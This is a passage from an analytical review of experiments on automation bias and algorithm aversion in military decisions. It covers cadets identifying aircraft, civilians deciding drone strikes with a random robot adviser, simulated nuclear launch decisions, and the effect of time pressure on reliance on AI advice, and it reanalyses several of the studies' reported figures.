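|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 12.1% | 24% | 6.5% | 13% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 22% | 6.1% | 12% |
| Extensively tested | 11.7% | 23% | 8.5% | 17% |
| Still in testing | 11.4% | 23% | 4.6% | 9% |

The comparisons within each sample are valid either way, since the conditions were about equally common. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for an untested one, while the young civilians made no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as a sign of justified confidence, meaning confidence based on evidence about the system. This habit would be useful in a real unit, where a test record would be informative.

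Whether the adviser was a human or an AI had no significant effect on either group. The paper's rates of automation bias cover only AI advice. If people switch their answers almost as often when a human analyst advises them, much of what looks like excessive faith in machines in those rates may be a general willingness to take advice.

### What the bias and aversion rates count

To measure mistakes, Kahn and colleagues took the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves, and sorted the responses into the four outcomes of correct use, automation bias, algorithm aversion and correct rejection. They also ran a regression on the trials in which the AI was wrong:

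| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Automation bias when the AI was wrong (model) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The difference in bias is statistically significant by both methods. In the regression, the 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. The difference in aversion is not significant.

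The bias rates in the regression, 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, are about twice as high mainly because they have a different denominator. The 9.0% is a share of all the trials counted, while the regression leaves out those in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. If the AI was wrong half the time, the public had about 796 chances to follow wrong advice and did so 143 times (18.0%), and the cadets had about 258 and did so 20 times (7.8%). The small remaining differences probably come from the regression's adjustments for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, and from missing answers to those questions. The regression's rates are more useful to an officer who wants to know how often people follow the AI when it is wrong.

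A more serious problem is that the aversion rates may include trials in which the AI did not contradict the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they excluded these trials, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. Participants completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people would produce about 5 × 4/9 × 702 = 1,560 easier trials with AI advice, and 236 cadets about 524. The published totals of 1,592 and 516 are very close to these numbers, whereas trials with a contradiction should number only half as many, about 780 and 262. The appendix to the version of 7 May 2026 does not settle the question.

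If the totals include cases where the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, the published rates greatly overstate aversion, because keeping that answer is counted as rejecting the AI's advice. The problem would be worse for the cadets, whose first answers were probably right more often, so more of their supposed rejections would be agreements.

A rough correction could show how much this matters. Suppose the AI was right in half of the 516 cadet trials, or 258, and the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, 77%. They would then have already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those 258 trials. Subtracting these from the 229 rejections leaves about 30 real ones, or roughly 50% of the 59 trials in which correct advice contradicted the cadets' first answers. The same calculation for the public, whose practice accuracy was 52%, gives about 80%. Bias would also change, to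 about 35% for the public and 10% for the cadets, if measured as a share of trials in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer.

These corrected figures should not replace the published ones, because they assume that people were as accurate under time pressure as in practice, and the cadets' aversion rate comes from only about 60 trials. The public's figures also imply that people followed wrong advice more often than correct advice (35% against 20%), which suggests that at least one assumption is wrong. But the corrected figures undermine one of the paper's conclusions. Kahn and colleagues infer from the two groups' similar aversion rates that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice. If the published totals include trials where people already agreed with the advice, cadets may well have been less prone to both automation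 bias and aversion.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' lower bias, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the suggestion as a finding. But the experiment tested each group once, without training anyone, and the groups differed in much more than training.

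Knowledge of AI is a weak explanation for why the cadets switched much less often than the public. The cadets knew more, with an average background index of 0.41 against 0.25 for the public, but in the regression AI background had no detectable relationship with bias. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the earlier curve, towards accurate calibration. But switching peaks at almost exactly 0.41 on the fitted curve, so the model predicts that cadets would switch at least as often as the public. This comparison is approximate because Kahn and colleagues changed the weights in the index.

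Skill at the task is a better explanation. When two independent judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, and neither answer is more likely in advance, the best guess is that the more accurate judge is right. A cadet who identifies 77% of aircraft correctly should therefore follow an adviser only if he thinks it is right more than 77% of the time, while someone who is guessing should follow any adviser he thinks is right more than half the time. So even if both groups had the same attitude to AI, the cadets should have switched less and made fewer of these errors.

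The regression adjusts for practice scores, and a gap of about 10 percentage points remains in its linear version. This is only weak evidence that skill doesn't explain the whole gap, because a score out of five pictures is a poor measure of skill. If every member of the public had guessed, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and the actual figure was 25. Adjusting for such a noisy measure leaves most of the real difference in skill unaccounted for.

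Including agreement would weaken the adjustment further. A skilled person is less inclined to follow wrong advice, but also starts with more correct answers that wrong advice could change. The two could offset each other and hide the effect of skill. A cleaner analysis would use only trials in which the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, and would measure skill with more practice pictures.

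Effort may also explain part of the gap. The practice pictures were clear and there was no time limit, so the civilians' average score, which was close to guessing, suggests that many of them misunderstood the instructions or weren't trying. Cadets answering a survey for a course at their own academy may have paid more attention.

Selection is another possibility, since people who go to West Point may have been better at this kind of task, or harder to sway, before any instruction. Nearly all the cadets are also from one country, while the civilians come from nine. Testing new cadets alongside those about to graduate would help separate the effects of education and selection.

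The surveys were also three years apart. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when chatbots and their mistakes had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. People can do the task without that knowledge, but they could still have become more or less willing to believe an AI. Kahn and colleagues also accept that some of the cadets' greater exposure to AI came from tools that appeared after the first survey.

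Among the public, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among the cadets they were outnumbered by 7 points. Cadets were also more likely to call AI dangerous, though less likely to call it sinister, and they were more enthusiastic about its benefits. Instruction at West Point or three years of using chatbots could have produced this mixture of enthusiasm and doubt.

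Evidence from outside this comparison strengthens the case for training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, draw on accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and military air defences to argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that such warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI system's bias. A warning is a much smaller intervention than four years at West Point, but researchers can assign only the warning at random.

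Even if training does explain the gap, the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now", Horowitz told Defense One. A much larger military sample suggests that over-reliance may not be the main problem. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Participants in the aircraft task did not have to weigh such harm, because a wrong answer only mislabelled a picture.

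## Wrong AI advice on killing and on nuclear attack warnings

Unlike the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, American civilians in a much cruder simulation readily deferred to AI advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked them to decide whether to fire a missile from a drone, with advice from a robot whose opinions were random. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their first answer more than half the time.

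### The drone task

Each participant flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemy fighters and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, heard the robot's opinion, answered and rated their confidence again, and then chose whether to fire or withdraw. They received no feedback on whether they had been right.

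The robot told participants that it could process this kind of image, that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. It did not analyse the images, because the researchers had programmed it to agree with half of each person's answers and dispute the other half, whether or not they were correct. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. They also explained that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so refusing to fire at anyone would not protect the innocent.

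The first experiment used 135 undergraduates and the second 423 American adults recruited online:

| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

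The falls in accuracy of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, almost everyone kept their answer, so accuracy over the whole task fell by roughly 9 and 12 points.

The larger fall does not quite fit the other figures. If the online adults had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, 44.8% of their final answers would have been correct. Holbrook and colleagues report that people reversed wrong answers more often, so the figure should be above 44.8%, but it is 41.3%. The discrepancy is too small to cast doubt on the main result.

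The robot's appearance made little difference. There was no detectable difference in reversals between undergraduates who sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid with a moving face and those who saw an animated version projected onto a screen. Online, people reversed in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that had no human shape, and 65.1% with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. It is safer to treat these three versions as equally persuasive. Holbrook and colleagues see a modest effect of humanlike conversation, but the matching terms in their regression have the opposite sign from these percentages.

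The robot's advice changed people's confidence even when it didn't change their answers. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became 16 points more confident, although its agreement carried no information. Those who kept their answer after it disagreed became 8 to 9 points less confident. Among the undergraduates, those who switched had started out less confident than those who kept their answer despite the robot's disagreement (49 versus 66), and were no more confident afterwards. Switching rates don't capture the effect of agreement. An officer who already expects an attack and hears a machine agree won't change the decision, but may stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

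### Was the trust unreasonable?

Judged by accuracy, any reliance on a random adviser is too much, but participants could hardly have known that the advice was random. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred this from how often the robot disagreed with them. That would have been difficult, because a good adviser can also disagree often. If someone is right 72% of the time, their adviser is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the two will disagree about four times in 12 on average, with roughly a one-in-six chance of six or more disagreements. Someone who is barely better than guessing should expect five or six disagreements even with an adviser that good.

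The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. People who believe a robot is better than they are at a task should usually follow it. Their mistake was believing this without having seen any evidence that the robot was accurate. But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to make sense of having followed it. Neither experiment included a human partner, who might have swayed participants just as much.

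The robot was more likely to talk people out of a strike than into one. In both experiments, the regression coefficients imply that people who had first seen an enemy had about twice the odds of reversing their decision on whether to kill as people who had first seen civilians. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to refrain. The Israeli results also suggest this. If this holds more widely, an adviser that errs equally in both directions would cause more mistaken restraint than mistaken force, though mistaken restraint also led to deaths in the drone task.

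According to UC Merced, Holbrook recommends consistent doubt. Uniform doubt would reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. The paper's more specific proposal is to make people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or to show it only when they ask. Similar measures reduced over-reliance in a study of meal planning. But the drone participants had already taken as long as they liked and committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it.

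The Israeli personnel probably behaved so differently partly because they had more to rely on than a half-remembered symbol. According to the abstract that Schneier reprinted, building explanations into the targeting system also reduced their aversion. That helps if the advice is right, but if explanations make wrong advice more acceptable too, trained soldiers could behave more like Holbrook's civilians.

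### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, followed by four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to report an attack to his superiors. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the warning false. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

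The Stanley Center argues that another officer might well have believed the system, and that people who are used to reliable automation would be less willing to question it today. A single incident can't confirm either claim. Petrov's position also made it unusually easy to doubt the warning. He could compare it with how a nuclear war would probably begin, which he could judge without the satellite data. And he only had to decide whether to pass on the warning, while others would have decided whether to retaliate.

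### Five crises with North Korea

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an experiment modelled on Petrov's situation, in which an AI system warns of a nuclear attack but the data people can read for themselves suggest otherwise. The experiment comes from an unpublished undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site.

The 113 participants worked through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. A low-risk indicator might read "no abnormalities", while a high-risk one might be a sudden near-silence in communications, possibly because North Korea was switching to secure channels before an attack. Participants had 105 seconds per crisis to estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike.

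One group worked without AI. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment, based on the same 25 indicators, that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. Tao had manipulated these assessments.

The first four crises served as training. After each decision, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked, so they could judge their own accuracy and the AI's. The AI was roughly right all four times for one group, but for the other it erred once, giving an unreasonably high risk estimate in a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look high-risk, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

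| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI right in all four training crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI wrong in one training crisis | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

Tao's summary gives only the percentages, so the counts are whole numbers worked out to match those percentages, the total of 113 and the published p-value. Tao also ran the scenarios on two language models, and they too launched more often with the AI's advice.

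Eighteen launches are too few to support a firm conclusion. The reliable AI raised the launch rate by 23 points, but given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 points. If two of the 11 people who launched had held back, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test.

### Is trusting a perfect record a bias?

Tao measures automation bias as the difference between the launch rates with and without the AI. This difference shows how much the AI influenced the launch decisions, but calling that influence a bias also requires knowing how much people should trust an AI after four correct assessments.

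An AI's record of four correct answers out of four is some evidence that it is accurate. A system that is right half the time would get all four right in only about 6% of attempts, compared with 41% for a system that is right 80% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a success rate from a short record when nothing else is known, gives an estimate of 83% for the AI's accuracy.

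Suppose a participant thinks the indicators imply a 10% chance of attack, and treats the AI's warning as a separate alarm that is 83% reliable. By Bayes' rule, the participant should then raise that estimate to about 36%.

Launching is harder to defend. Across all five crises, participants became more likely than not to launch once their own estimate passed about 61%. To reach 61% after the AI's warning, a participant would have needed an initial estimate of about 24%, which is high for data that looked low-risk. The calculation also gives the warning too much weight, because it treats the warning as separate evidence when it was based entirely on indicators the participant had just read.

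The people who launched may have been right to give the AI more weight than the calculation allows, because they were amateurs with under two minutes to interpret 25 indicators, and the AI might have understood the pattern better than they did. But even someone who accepted the AI's figure completely would have been launching nuclear weapons with a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming. A 61% threshold means treating a needless nuclear strike as only about 1.6 times as bad as failing to preempt a real one. Much of the danger in these results therefore comes from how readily participants would fire at a given risk.

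*The Development of Overtrust* has a similar difficulty. Participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could call to check on it or go on a jungle trip instead. After several successful feedings the robot failed, and the study counts participants who had skipped the call as overtrusting. But whether skipping the call was a mistake depends on how likely a failure seemed beforehand and how bad it would be, and the fact that the robot failed doesn't establish either.

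### What the comparison leaves out

Tao acknowledges that the experiment had no group with a human adviser, and that a credible human assessment might have swayed people just as much. In the aircraft experiments, advice from humans and AI had similar effects. The decision to use nuclear weapons might be different because it is moral as well as factual. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, people with a robot adviser often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But these are self-reports, and people can move towards advice while insisting they don't trust it.

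Comparing the AI with a human adviser who had the same four-round record and gave the same 67% forecast and recommendation would show how much of the effect comes from the AI label. Tao's experiment also presents the forecast together with the recommendation to strike. Some participants may have believed the forecast, while others may have taken the recommendation as an instruction. Adding a group that saw only the forecast could separate these two effects.

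People's willingness to use nuclear weapons also changes even without advice from an AI or a person. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of using them as projected US troop deaths rose. A strike that would kill thousands of civilians could also win support as a lesser evil when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. Anyone advised to strike first faces the same comparison.

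Tao's participants also had a narrow range of choices. Petrov could wait for confirmation, but they could only choose whether to launch, with no option to put forces on alert or call the other side. Tao points out that an alert caused by a false warning could itself start a spiral of escalation, but the study couldn't detect this because it asked only about launching.

The sample also limits the conclusions. Of the participants, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise, 7% (about eight people across three groups) had expertise in nuclear security, and 9% had a military affiliation. Comparing the groups can still show that a few good experiences with an AI make some people more willing to act on its warning, but not how often a president or a warning officer would do so. Three of 34 people launched a nuclear first strike on low-risk data with no AI involved, which suggests that the launch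 rates are weak evidence of how real decision-makers would act.

Tao says the effect could be smaller in reality, because officials might work harder at a decision that could kill millions and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because a real system might analyse thousands of indicators that nobody could check, and its users might have years of good experience with it.

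### Seeing the system fail

Tao concludes that seeing one failure "inoculated" participants against automation bias, and recommends training operators with simulated failures. People may see little reason to check the AI's assessment against the indicators until it makes a visible mistake. This mistake could also have shown participants where to look, because the AI's number was high while the indicators showed little cause for alarm.

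The fifth crisis was the same kind of case, so participants may have learned to recognise one type of error without becoming more careful in general. Training them on a different failure, such as a low risk assessment despite alarming indicators, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Judgement also may not have fully recovered. The launch rates were 8.8% and 9.1%, but the groups had only 34 and 44 people, so the true rates could differ by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

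Some of Tao's participants may well have come to distrust the AI too much, as Dietvorst's did after watching a good model make mistakes. The experiment could not detect this because the AI's warning in the fifth crisis was meant to be wrong, so a participant who thought slightly less of the AI and one who had decided never to listen to it again would both have held fire. By Laplace's rule, three correct assessments out of four still suggest an accuracy of about 67%, and a warning from such a system should raise a 10% estimate to about 18%. Tao reports that the AI did not significantly sway this group's estimates, which could mean excessive distrust or a sensible adjustment too small for the sample to reveal.

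The experiments have not tested how operators respond in a crisis when an AI that has failed once gives a correct warning that the indicators only weakly support. Without that test, we can't tell whether failure training makes operators better calibrated or just less responsive. Less responsive operators would act on fewer false alarms, but they would also be more likely to miss a real attack.

Real operators would also get worse feedback than Tao's participants, who found out after every training crisis whether the AI had been right. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles see false alarms but have never seen a real attack, so they can learn little from experience about how well the system would perform in one. If they use several AI systems, they may not know which one was at fault. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026)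 uses a game to study how people assign responsibility among AI agents when outcomes are delayed.

### Nuclear simulations in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no published replication of Tao's experiment. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach (2025) says that much of the supposed knowledge in this area rests on theory and historical analogy. He calls for experimental wargames simple enough to repeat dozens or hundreds of times with and without an AI adviser. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, examines whether decision-support systems push nuclear decisions towards escalation, using theoretical analysis supplemented by reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine.

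The closest thing to a new test is a workshop by the same network, described in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026). Groups that included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through one simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round used ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third also had an AI tool that flagged points where bias could enter the decision but made no recommendations.

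Workshop participants trusted AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it didn't. One said it "gave us confidence", which fits the jump in confidence when Holbrook's robot agreed with people. The dismissals fit less well, since most of Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot when it contradicted them. People with professional knowledge may have firmer views to defend, or groups may hold on to a shared view more stubbornly than individuals do. The workshop's results don't distinguish between these explanations. There was no separate control group, and every group played the rounds in the same order, so participants had already been through the crisis twice when the bias warnings appeared.

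## What time pressure does to reliance on AI advice

Tao's participants had 105 seconds for each nuclear crisis, and the people who identified aircraft had ten seconds or less. Neither experiment measured how time pressure affected reliance on advice, which requires varying the time limit. Several researchers have done this, mostly with civilian tasks such as solving puzzles, comparing faces and reading medical images.

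### Deadlines, stakes and mental load

"Pressure" in a crisis can mean a deadline, high stakes or a heavy mental load, and each could push reliance in either direction.

A deadline leaves less time to check advice, which makes people more likely to accept it. But advice also takes time to read and weigh, so someone in a hurry may ignore it and keep the answer they already have. High stakes are a reason to check more carefully, though they may also make people want to share responsibility with a machine. Mental load, meaning how much a person has to keep track of at once, could also raise or lower reliance. An officer with as much to do as the captain of the Vincennes might let a machine take over some of the work or never look at its output.

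Experiments seldom separate these pressures. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a thesis, used time limits to create mental load in a game about trusting other players. Neither the time limits nor the source of the advice (ChatGPT or another participant) significantly changed how often people followed it. But the time limits always came in the second half, so practice or fatigue could have hidden an effect. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used both time limits and a cash bonus to raise the pressure, though a bonus is a weak substitute for the stakes of a war. The effects were mixed and depended on how the AI explained its advice.

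A deadline usually makes a person's judgement worse and leaves the AI system's accuracy unchanged, so the person should rely on the system more. Even a clear rise in reliance would therefore not prove that pressure makes people gullible. Suppose an analyst and an AI system are equally accurate, which justifies a weight of advice of 0.5. If a deadline makes the analyst's typical error 50% larger, the best weight rises to about 0.69. An analyst who raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would still be relying on the system too little.

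### Time to look and time to decide

A deadline can cut the time for examining the evidence or the time for considering the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied both. Their participants answered spatial reasoning and counting problems alone, saw an AI suggestion and then gave a final answer. Less time to examine the problem had different effects on the two tasks. With more time for the final decision, people were more likely to follow the AI. They tended to stick to their first answers, so a short deadline at that stage led them to follow less bad advice but also less good advice.

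In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 Americans whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but there was no time limit for answering. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again. They had been told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

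The system's verdict improved accuracy at every viewing time, and most when people had seen the faces only briefly. Average accuracy was still below the system's own, so most people would have done better by always copying it. The extra reliance therefore looks sensible, or even too small. But when the system was wrong, its verdict lowered accuracy at all three viewing times. Each participant saw only two wrong verdicts per viewing time, which is little evidence about how a deadline affects people's ability to catch errors. An earlier experiment by Hua and colleagues, which used an easier set of faces, had similar results, but they were not statistically significant.

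### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether it matters when people see the AI's recommendation. Participants prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens, a logic puzzle in which everything needed for the answer was on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

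In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red when it ran out, but the limit was not enforced. Overreliance here means the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's final answer.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, advice first | 41% | 59% |
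| Overreliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle, own answer first | 79 | 55 |
| Accuracy, no AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy, advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, own answer first | 79% | 76% |

The timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when advice came first, a statistically significant increase, and by 8 points when people answered first. The 10-point difference between these rises could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 8.5 points, judging by the published figures. It is therefore weak evidence that answering first protects people from the effects of time pressure. There is better evidence that, among people under time pressure, those who answered first copied fewer of the AI's mistakes (44% against 59%).

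Some of the apparent overreliance may be coincidence. People working without the AI also made more mistakes under the timer, and hurried people will sometimes reach the AI's wrong answer on their own, which the measure still counts as overreliance. Despite copying the AI, people who had its advice lost only about 3 points of accuracy under the timer, while people without it lost 15.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When the advice was shown first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant, probably because people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was gone. If soldiers behave the same way, a crew trained to react quickly, as the Patriot crews of 2003 were, may hurry through a crisis that allows more time.

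Most of these results fit the explanation that people who are short of time tend to keep whatever answer is already in front of them. They keep the AI's answer if it arrives with the problem, but if they have already worked out their own, they keep that unless they barely saw the evidence and have little confidence in their answer. Swaroop and colleagues offer a similar account based on anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. They cite work by Rastogi and others in which extra time helped people move away from an AI's recommendation. No experiment here tests the whole explanation, but if it is right, the layout of a warning display matters, because a screen that labels a radar track "hostile" as soon as the track appears gives the operator the machine's answer first.

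### Pathologists and soldiers

Most of these participants were members of the public recruited online, and professionals might handle pressure better. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

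Reliance was significantly higher under the time limit. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports reliance of 0.49 without the limit and 0.55 with it, on a scale from ignoring the AI to adopting its estimate. It appears to analyse the same 560 estimates, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Some of the change between a pathologist's two estimates may be ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist may give different answers to the same image weeks apart, even without advice.

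Wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct estimate in about 7% of cases. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, though that difference is based on at most 40 or so cases. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Overall, the AI improved the experts' estimates and made up for some of the accuracy they lost to the time limit when working alone.

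The experiment closest to a military decision is Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. At Belgium's Royal Military Academy, 36 cadets and officers played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and worked both with and without AI recommendations. In some scenarios the right choice was obvious. In others, attacking risked harming civilians or infrastructure, while holding back risked harm to allied troops.

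Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no significant effect of either the deadline or the AI on these rates. Participants may still have relied on the AI. Someone who would attack in six dilemmas out of ten would have the same attack rate if they always obeyed an AI that recommended attacking in a different set of six. To measure reliance, the researchers would have had to report how often participants followed the recommendations and how often they followed wrong ones.

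Salatino and colleagues did find that participants felt less responsible for their decisions with AI support. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating fell from 75 to 69. The shorter deadline lowered it by about another 2 points, and by slightly more in the dilemmas. They take this as evidence that time pressure leads to overreliance, but a person can feel rushed, and so less responsible, without having deferred to the AI.

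Research on security screening, another job in which a missed threat can kill, is also hard to summarise. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure, mostly because people missed more targets. An automated aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. In a related study, Rieger and Manzey gave people 9 or 4.5 seconds per X-ray. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, while Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people can follow a machine less often and still accept many of its errors.

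Salatino and colleagues also describe a study by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. This is the clearest sign that a deadline weakens checking in a task resembling military command, though the task did not involve deciding whether to start a war.

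### What checking costs

The obvious remedies for overreliance all take time. In the alien puzzle, people under the timer who had to answer before seeing the advice took 14 seconds (about a third) longer than those who saw it at once. Their overreliance was 15 points lower, but their accuracy was almost the same (76% against 74%), possibly because they also rejected more good advice.

That risk also comes up in Fogliato and colleagues (2022), who compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Swaroop and colleagues cite this study for the concern that experts pay less attention to a recommendation after working to reach their own conclusion. The radiologists and the puzzle solvers without a timer took about as long with either order, so the delay may matter mainly when people are already rushing.

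Researchers used to associate automation bias mostly with multitasking, but Rosbach and colleagues note that David Lyell and others have also observed it in people doing a single task. This suggests that the difficulty of checking a machine's output against other evidence may contribute by itself. Even when a check is easy, people may not do it, as happened aboard the Vincennes.

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on what the delay would cost. Suppose a commander will act on an alarm unless a check shows it to be false. Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is false, *r* the share of false alarms that the check catches, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *D* the loss from waiting if the attack is real. Assume also that the check never dismisses a real attack. Checking is worthwhile when:

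*qrC* > (1 − *q*)*D*

Suppose an alarm has an 83% chance of being real and a check catches half of all false alarms. If acting needlessly is as bad as failing to act against a real attack, the check is worthwhile only if waiting forfeits less than about a tenth of the benefit of acting. If acting needlessly is nine times worse, as it might be for retaliation, the check is worthwhile even if waiting forfeits 90% of the benefit. For moving bombers out of danger, where a needless move is one-nineteenth as bad as a missed attack, the check is not worthwhile if waiting forfeits even 1% of the benefit. These ratios are invented, but they suggest that requiring the same check before every action would be too slow for precautions that do little harm if needless, and perhaps too lax for irreversible actions. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military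 Operations*, similarly argues for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die.

An AI system can also prompt people to think without telling them what to do. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a chess study that compared recommended moves with signals that only drew the player's attention. For expert players, the signals provided more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move, while weaker players gained less. Players also performed worse after following a recommended move, even though the recommendations were highly accurate. But a prompt to think helps only people with the time and energy to respond, so an inexperienced officer with one minute would probably get little from it.

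Explanations have a similar problem, because people must read them to catch an error with them. In the alien puzzle, every recommendation came with a short, easily verified explanation, but people under the timer still copied 59% of the AI's bad recommendations when they saw the advice first. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because nobody received advice without one.

It may be possible to slow down only the people who need it. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from participants' behaviour in the first half of a session who would over-rely on the AI in the second half. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who relied most on the AI were right about 55% of the time when they saw its advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half were not significantly more accurate when they answered first. This was an exploratory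 analysis of a logic puzzle, but armed forces could look for the same pattern in exercises, where officers respond to many alarms and the right answers are known.

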